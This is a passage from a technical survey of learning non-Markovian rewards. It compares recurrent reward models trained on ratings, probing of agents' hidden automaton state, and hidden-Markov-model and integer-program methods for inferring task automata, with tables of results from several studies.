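For example, if β = 1, a demonstration has a total reward of 2 and the robot's two trajectories have 1 and 0, the probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the learned reward put any pair of demonstration and robot trajectory in the wrong order, the probability would fall below 0.5 and the loss would exceed ln 2, about 0.69. A total loss below ln 2 therefore guarantees that the learned reward orders every such pair as the teacher did.

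Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with a simulated teacher and a limited amount of feedback. With both comparisons and successful demonstrations, it beat the baselines on all four. In a running task, for instance, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best baseline. Using more kinds of feedback didn't always help. When the total amount of feedback was similar, successful demonstrations alone gave the best result on two of the tasks.

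LEOPARD's reward model scores each step separately, so these results don't test memory. The formula above uses only total rewards, and the full loss also penalises differences between the rewards of successive steps. A recurrent network that gives a reward at each step could supply both. However, a flexible network can use any difference between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, even one that doesn't matter to the task. If the courier's demonstrations always alternate between depots, remembering whether the trip number is odd or even separates them from the robot's mistakes as well as remembering the last depot does. A rating or comparison of a run in which one depot was closed would distinguish the two memories. A stated reason such as "A had the last parcel" might also do so, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* collects reasons along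 with comparisons.

### What a network can learn from ratings

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trained recurrent reward models on several thousand rated trajectories per task. The models were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks with their memory limited to two numbers.

In four of the five tasks, a robot moves around a square and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but the recorded state contains only its position. In one of these tasks, the robot must collect a key first. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the robot has spent in a charging zone. The charge rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so a reward machine would need 51 nodes to track it exactly, whereas the network's memory can store it as a single number. In the fifth task, a spacecraft must spend 50 time steps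 on a landing pad, take off again and hover.

On the key task, a model without memory predicted total ratings with a mean squared error of 7.76. Three recurrent models had errors between 0.36 and 0.49, but the one with the smallest error was poor at identifying which steps had earned the reward. Its squared error for single steps was 0.010, close to the memoryless model's 0.011, while the most accurate model on single steps had an error of 0.001. The model with the smallest error on totals had learned to predict only the total, and Early and colleagues calculated its step rewards afterwards by subtracting successive predictions. The model that was most accurate on single steps produced a reward at every step during training and received the current step directly as well as through its memory.

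Early and colleagues then trained robots on the learned rewards and gave each robot the reward model's memory as part of its state. This state is like the product MDP's, with h in place of the node. Robots trained with the best reward model performed nearly as well as robots given the true reward and true hidden state, and better on two tasks, including the spacecraft. Robots that received the true reward but no memory did poorly.

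A program that had the correct answers produced the ratings. Early and colleagues also swapped some ratings between trajectories to imitate human mistakes. In most cases, they had to swap at least 30 per cent before the best model predicted as badly as the memoryless model did with clean ratings. Real people's mistakes are less random. For example, people may judge an experience mainly by its best moment and its end, and a recurrent model would learn this bias as part of the goal. Early and colleagues leave open whether a robot should then maximise the biased reward.

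The method also assumes that the hidden memory affects only the reward. This holds when a key only determines whether the treasure gives a reward, but not when the key also opens a locked door, because it then changes where the robot can go.

### When an agent earns reward without tracking the state

A network with enough memory for a task may still not learn to use that memory. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tests this with reinforcement learning on automata whose states the agent never sees. The agent and the environment build a sequence of symbols together. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols and the time remaining, and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

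In the parity task, the agent must finish with an even number of 1s. An agent that knows whether the count is even before the last symbol always succeeds when it controls that symbol and succeeds half the time when it doesn't, so the best possible success rate is 75 per cent. Random play succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible rate. Allchin reports all rewards as fractions of the best possible rate, which dynamic programming can calculate because the automaton is known.

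A second measurement tests the network's memory by using a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity. If always guessing the most common state is right 50 per cent of the time and the probe is right 80 per cent, the probe has recovered 60 per cent of the possible improvement. Allchin also trained networks directly on the true states to check that the networks could represent those states. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, predicted the state perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A transformer scored 54 per cent on longer parity sequences, where guessing scores 50.

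Reinforcement learning with the same GRU gave much worse results. Under A2C, a relatively weak algorithm, the network did no better than random play on parity, and the probe did no better than guessing. Training five times as long changed neither result. On a similar task, in which the symbols must form a binary number divisible by 3, the longer run raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe improved too. In a later experiment, PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached 0.94 on divisibility by 3 but only 0.46 on divisibility by 11.

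Allchin then generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained five networks on each with PPO. An automaton counted as a state failure if the probes recovered less than half of the possible improvement on average, and as solved if they recovered at least half and the reward was at least 0.85.

| Type of automaton | Number | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | Solved |
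|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so earlier states can always be worked out from the current state and the symbols read since. The courier's odd–even bit works this way because every trip flips it, but the last-depot bit doesn't, because a delivery to A sets it to A whatever it was before. The drying rule isn't a permutation automaton either, since a blue tile leads to Wet from both Dry and Wet. Both goals are therefore of the easier, non-permutation type, although 20 of the 50 automata of that type also failed.

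Allchin suggests that permutation automata are hard because random symbols hide the effect of early choices. On parity, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes odd and even equally likely again. Until the agent learns to react to later symbols, its early choices don't affect its average reward unless it controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, it controls all of them in about one in 1,000 episodes. The explanation is tentative because the calculation doesn't describe all of training.

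Of the 106 automata whose state the probes didn't recover, only two had a reward of at least 0.85. But on one task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, the reward was only 0.41 even though the probe could read the state well. A low reward therefore doesn't show whether the network lacks the memory or fails to act on it.

The results apply mostly to small, artificial automata. Allchin also tested the 20-state rule that validates product barcodes, and the network failed to learn its state. Simplified automata from seven real business and medical process logs were all learnable, and none was a permutation automaton.

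### From reinforcement learning to reward inference

Allchin's agents learn behaviour from the true reward, which is the reverse of IRL, so the failure rate of 86 in 103 doesn't estimate how often a recurrent reward model would fail. A model trained on ratings doesn't have to discover good actions, and it can reuse the same rated trajectory many times. Some of the difficulty may remain, though, because a rating at the end of a long trajectory gives little information about which step mattered.

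The result matters more directly for IRL methods that train an agent on each candidate reward and compare its behaviour with the expert's. If the agent fails to track the hidden state, its behaviour will differ from the expert's even under the true reward, and the IRL method may change a correct reward. Giving the agent the reward model's memory, as Early and colleagues did, avoids this problem if that memory tracks the hidden state correctly.

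Even a reward with the right optimal policy may be useless for training. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) trains agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember what it has found. The table shows how often two of the paper's six networks succeeded under different rewards. RetNet is a newer alternative to recurrent designs such as the GRU.

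| Reward | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 14% | 16% |
| Small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 0% |
| Progress along the path | 31% | 75% |
| Returning to known tiles | 3% | 7% |

The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, because an agent that knows the path is never penalized. But it stopped every network from learning, since an agent can only find the path by sometimes leaving it. The last two rewards are given equally often, but only the reward for progress helps the agent learn what to remember. An explicit automaton makes such rewards easier to design, because a change of node can mark progress. With a recurrent reward model, a designer would first have to work out which changes in h indicate progress.

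### Learning the product MDP as a hidden Markov model

Statistical learning can also produce an explicit automaton. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) starts with a robot that explores at random. The robot sees its position, the labels and whether it has earned a reward, but not its progress through the task. Because its policy is fixed, the product MDP becomes a hidden Markov model, a system that moves randomly between hidden states and produces an observation in each. The hidden state is the pair of tile and node, and the observation is the tile and the reward.

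Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and then go upstairs, on a grid of 25 tiles with three nodes. The method has three stages:

1. It learns how the robot moves between tiles, then makes three copies of this map, one for each node. It gives every transition between copies a tiny probability and adjusts all the probabilities with the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation–maximisation. The stairs pay only after a visit to the coffee tile, so the algorithm learns that this tile leads from the first copy to the second.
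2. It extracts the automaton. From a given tile and node, all moves onto tiles with the same label must lead to the same node, so the method merges any nodes that break this rule. This takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of hidden states, whereas the standard procedure can take exponential time.
3. It tests whether each label matters by merging the nodes that the label connects. If the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded sequence correctly, the method drops the label.

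The last stage is partly a guess. If every route to the stairs crosses a carpet, the recordings fit both a task that requires the carpet and a task that ignores it. Abate and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the product MDP may not be enough to determine the automaton. Their method chooses the task with fewer labels. This is reasonable, but it could fail in a house where the robot can avoid the carpet.

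The tests used grids of up to 25 tiles and automata of up to five nodes. On the largest problem, the second stage took 0.43 seconds and the third less than a thousandth of a second, so the first stage took almost all the time. An older SAT-based method ran for 150,000 seconds without finding the five-node automaton, even on a grid of nine tiles.

Expert demonstrations can't replace the random runs on their own, because the method needs observed rewards, failures as well as successes, and a policy that tries every action. Abate and colleagues chose episode lengths at which random exploration completed the task 20 to 50 per cent of the time. A long task would need either very long episodes or a better way to explore. The method also needs labels and an upper limit on the number of nodes.

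Hyde and Santos avoid the labels by treating particular moves as possible triggers for a change of node. They formulate the search as an integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible pair of nodes before and after each recorded step. With three nodes, a hundred trajectories of 50 steps need 45,000 variables. An earlier reward can also act as a trigger, which shortens the search when one reward depends on another. But a trigger such as "moving from tile 7 to tile 8" loses its meaning on a new map, where a label such as "coffee" would still apply.

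### Choosing between a network and an automaton

The methods differ most in what someone has to provide.

| Method | Information about the goal | Labels needed? | Largest memory tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent reward model (Early and colleagues) | Ratings of several thousand trajectories | No | Two continuous numbers |
| Hidden Markov model (Abate and colleagues) | Rewards during random exploration | Yes | 5 nodes |
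| Bayesian search (Topper and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 demonstrations | Yes | 4 nodes |
| SAT solver (Shehab and colleagues) | Expert's exact action probabilities | Not always | 4 nodes |

None of these tests involved a large task memory. The network has a clear advantage when the goal depends on a quantity such as charge or elapsed time, which an automaton would need many nodes to record. The network can also handle larger observations, although there is little evidence for this on tasks with memory. Early and colleagues' spacecraft has eight state variables, and they leave images to future work. Baert, Leroux and Simoens inferred reward machines from images for robotic manipulation, so explicit automata aren't confined to grids either.

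An automaton is easier to check. The charger automaton has four nodes and four labels, so a person can read all 16 transitions and notice that brown doesn't lead from Wet to Dry. Allchin's GRU has about 63,000 parameters. Early and colleagues could plot the two numbers in their network's memory and test them with hand-written trajectories, but they already knew what the memory should contain.

Allchin's probe has the same limitation, because training it requires the true states. For an unknown goal, a designer can only test guesses, for example with one probe for the last depot and another for odd and even trips. If the two guesses always agree in the test trajectories, both probes will succeed. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Allchin therefore shifted the network's activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different state. In seven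 networks that had extra training to predict states or observations, the action changed as expected 32 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for a shift of equal size in a random direction.

A correct automaton works for histories of any length because it applies the same transitions at every step, but a network may fail on longer histories. Allchin fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the automaton's state without writing out any reasoning. On the divisibility tasks, the models recovered 48 to 62 per cent of the possible improvement after 8 symbols but only 13 to 25 per cent after 24, where the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and different training might do better. Anyone using a history-reading reward model on long tasks should still test it on trajectories longer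 than those in its training data.

A language model could instead write the automaton or an LTL formula from an instruction, so the designer would not have to use the formal notation. The designer would still need to check the result against example trajectories, because an English instruction can be ambiguous about "until" in the same way as the gravel rule.

The two approaches can also work together. L*, the algorithm that Memarian and colleagues used, builds an automaton from queries about which sequences succeed. A trained reward model could provide the answers in place of a demonstrator, including those about charging a wet robot, without risk to the robot. The automaton would inherit the model's mistakes, but a person could read the automaton to look for them.
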